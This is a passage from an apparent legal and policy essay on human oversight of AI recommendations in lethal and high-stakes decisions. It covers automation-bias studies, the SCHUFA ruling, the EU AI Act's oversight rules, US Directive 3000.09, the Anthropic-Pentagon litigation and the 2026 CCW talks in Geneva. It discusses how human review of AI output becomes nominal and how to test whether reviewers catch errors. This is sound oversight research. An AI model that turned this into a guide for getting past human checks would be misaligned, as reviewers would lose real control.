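Suppose the system reports that the aircraft is a cargo flight with only hijackers on board. The minister believes the report, fires, and kills 150 passengers. In German law a mistake about the facts rules out intent, though she could still be guilty of negligent killing. Similarly, under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. So the system's error can support a defence, provided she really believed the report.

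The strength of the minister's defence depends on what she knew about the system. If it had identified cargo flights correctly 999 times in 1,000, relying on it was reasonable. If the screen showed a 30% chance of passengers and she fired anyway, she was not mistaken about the risk. A German court might conclude that she had accepted the passengers' deaths as a possible result, which German law treats as a form of intent. A designer who hides the 30% to keep the screen simple therefore strengthens her defence while reducing the passengers' protection.

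A mistake about the law helps her less. The system might count the passengers correctly but label the missile "lawful" because nobody has updated its filter since 2005. German law excuses such a mistake only if she could not have avoided it. Defendants have sometimes met this test by showing that they relied on careful advice from an independent lawyer. A label from the ministry's own software is a poor substitute for such advice, especially for a minister who employs lawyers.

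### When the advice is the decision

These four cases rest on the assumption that the minister makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar assumption in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a customer with a poor score, and the customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline and said that it merely informed the banks, which made the decisions themselves.

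Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges also saw a gap in the customer's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the customer could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

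The ruling does not cover the minister's system, because the regulation excludes national security and police work has separate rules. It could matter in a hospital. If doctors almost always give the ventilator to the patient a triage tool ranks first, the ranking may legally count as the decision. The hospital would then need an exception that allows automated decisions, and the exceptions for health data are narrow.

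By analogy, *SCHUFA* also weakens the best argument for letting a system recommend killing, which is that advice does not authorise anyone to kill and the minister still decides. If ministers follow the advice in almost every case, the people who chose the 13% threshold have in effect made the decision in advance. The analogy is imperfect because a bank may refuse thousands of loans on the basis of a score, so a court can see a pattern, whereas a minister may face only one hijacking in her career, and exercises might be the only evidence of what she would do.

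Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* makes a related argument about war, distinguishing software that presents information from software that produces a list of people to attack. An officer using the first kind can work out for herself whether someone is a lawful target. Villar argues that when the software produces a list, it has already selected which facts matter, and the officer lacks the context to judge the result, so her approval is only nominal. This is persuasive if the officer sees only a name and a rating. But Villar applies the argument to such systems in general, and an officer who receives a name could still watch the person's house, read the intercepted calls and ask an analyst who knows the area. Whether her approval is nominal depends on whether the army lets her make such checks before she answers.

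### The AI Act's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to override. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

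Article 14 sets a stricter requirement for software that identifies people remotely from their face or another bodily feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where they find it disproportionate.

Under these rules, the ambulance dispatcher will be able to change a call's priority, and her employer must have trained her to do so. The rules do not oblige her to disagree with the software, nor do they specify how many seconds she should have for each call.

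The minister gets none of this if her system falls under the exemption for military and national security systems in Article 2(3). But the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also used for law enforcement or public security comes under the Act for that use. A peacetime hijacking is a crime, and the German court treated the air force's role in one as help for the police. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system built for hijackings is a public security system. The lawyer would still have to show that it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, and none of them mentions hijacked aircraft.

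### Do people override?

A right to override a recommendation protects people only if it is used. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would use it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They showed participants pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each labeled as an enemy or a civilian. One image reappeared without its label, and they had to decide whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decisions.

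The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it might be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants still reversed their identification about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to not much better than chance afterwards.

Changing one's mind could be reasonable. Someone who is 70% sure and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time should switch when it disagrees. The participants went wrong because they had no way to find out how accurate the robot was. They were civilians in a game, but an officer with a new system and no record of its errors would be in much the same position.

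Experience with AI may help, but a little can make things worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A one-day course for ministers might therefore be worse than no course, because it could lead them to rely too much on AI.

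In a newer trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and all could consult or ignore advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and had no comparison group without advice, but it shows that medical expertise and a course on AI were not enough to cancel out bad advice.

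Reviewers may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28% of examinations before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain part of the drop.

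Overriding a recommendation can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

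### What a real review needs

The example of the successful judges suggests that the minister most needs information that does not come from the system. If she sees only the system's summary, her agreement adds almost nothing to its recommendation. A fighter pilot's view of the cockpit or a call to the airline can show her that the system is wrong. In war, the duty to verify a target already requires such checks where feasible.

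She also needs time to use the information. Four minutes may be enough to hear one pilot's report but not to question the estimate, so experts have to do that before the system goes into service. If a ministry expects decisions in 20 seconds, it should admit that the real decision is made when the settings are chosen, and review those settings as carefully as an order to fire.

The officer reviewing a recommendation also needs the authority to refuse it. If her commander counts approved targets, she has a strong reason not to refuse, even if she formally can. Section 11 of the Soldiers Act protects a soldier who refuses an order that violates dignity, but it does not obviously protect one who refuses to approve a target that looks lawful because the evidence seems thin. A rule that no one may be put at a disadvantage for asking for more evidence would help.

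Finally, somebody must keep records of what the system showed, what else the official knew, and what she decided and why. Without them, an inquiry cannot tell whether she considered the decision or acted automatically. The number of overrides is not enough. If 10 of a system's 100 recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each reject 10, one may have caught every error and the other none.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who rejects at random |
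|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Share of all recommendations overridden | 10% | 10% |

Both have the same override rate, but only one is a safeguard. An armed force can find out which it has by planting known errors in exercises, as the researchers did with the doctors in Pakistan.

### The American directive

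The main American policy on these matters is the current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but does not require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected and some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that intercept incoming missiles.

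The directive also requires that trained operators be able to readily understand their screen and controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

The directive's rules on testing and controls may not cover a system that only advises, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. The rules would probably apply to the minister's software if it were part of the missile system, and probably not if it ran on a separate laptop, although the advice and the danger would be the same. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research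 and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) would likewise extend oversight to AI that advises on lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final decision. One risk they name is that commanders will defer to faulty advice.

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment. There is also a case for annual review, because software changes quickly and the Pentagon had reissued the directive only once since 2012. Tan (2026), who wants tighter definitions, wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and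 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Congress may put some of this into law. A Senate panel approved rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a means of stopping them, and records of the data and logic behind the choice of target, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate's draft defence bill would also forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define them, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This restriction could cover decision support, which the directive mostly does not address. Unless Congress or a court defines the phrase, an army could probably meet this requirement with a very brief approval.

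### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set its own limit on how the Pentagon could use the model. The $200 million contract they had signed in July 2025 prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before.

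On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in his department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

Anthropic argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers and was punishing the company for its views, in breach of the First Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while calling it a danger. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. Thayer (2026) defends that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute,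 a think tank. He argues that commanders face operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it.

Both sides accept that Anthropic could refuse to sell, so the lawsuits are about whether the government may do more than buy elsewhere. On 27 August Judge Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the designations. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical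 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The appeals court held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the procurement statute and the constitution. It did not rule on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or wise.

Both sides have a good argument about who should set the limit. The government can argue that voters can remove it but not a software company, and that an officer in the middle of an operation needs to know that her tools will work. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and American law has few specific rules on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The judges' remarks about unpredictability also help Anthropic's case in one respect, because a model too unpredictable for the Pentagon's supply chain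 seems a poor choice for an unsupervised weapon.

Anthropic's limit would not have affected the minister's system, because a person gives the order to fire. Villar criticizes the company for drawing a red line that makes human approval look like the main safeguard, when the person approving may know very little.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments were discussing a treaty at the same time. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. At a five-day conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, most governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The legal news site Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

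The states agreed on a weaker text. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

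Russia maintained that the law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the group that wanted a binding protocol. The majority argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

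Russia's argument is partly right, because the bans on targeting civilians and on excessive harm apply to every weapon, and commanders must take precautions whatever software they use. But those rules do not settle how much a person must know or decide before a weapon fires, which is the main point in dispute. Voluntary norms could address that question sooner than a treaty, though a state under pressure in wartime could drop them without legal consequences.

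Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, concludes that states that want binding rules must now seek them elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than 100 states joined each treaty, but Russia and the United States joined neither.

The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty might not apply to a minister who has four minutes to decide, sees one recommendation on a screen and gives the order herself.
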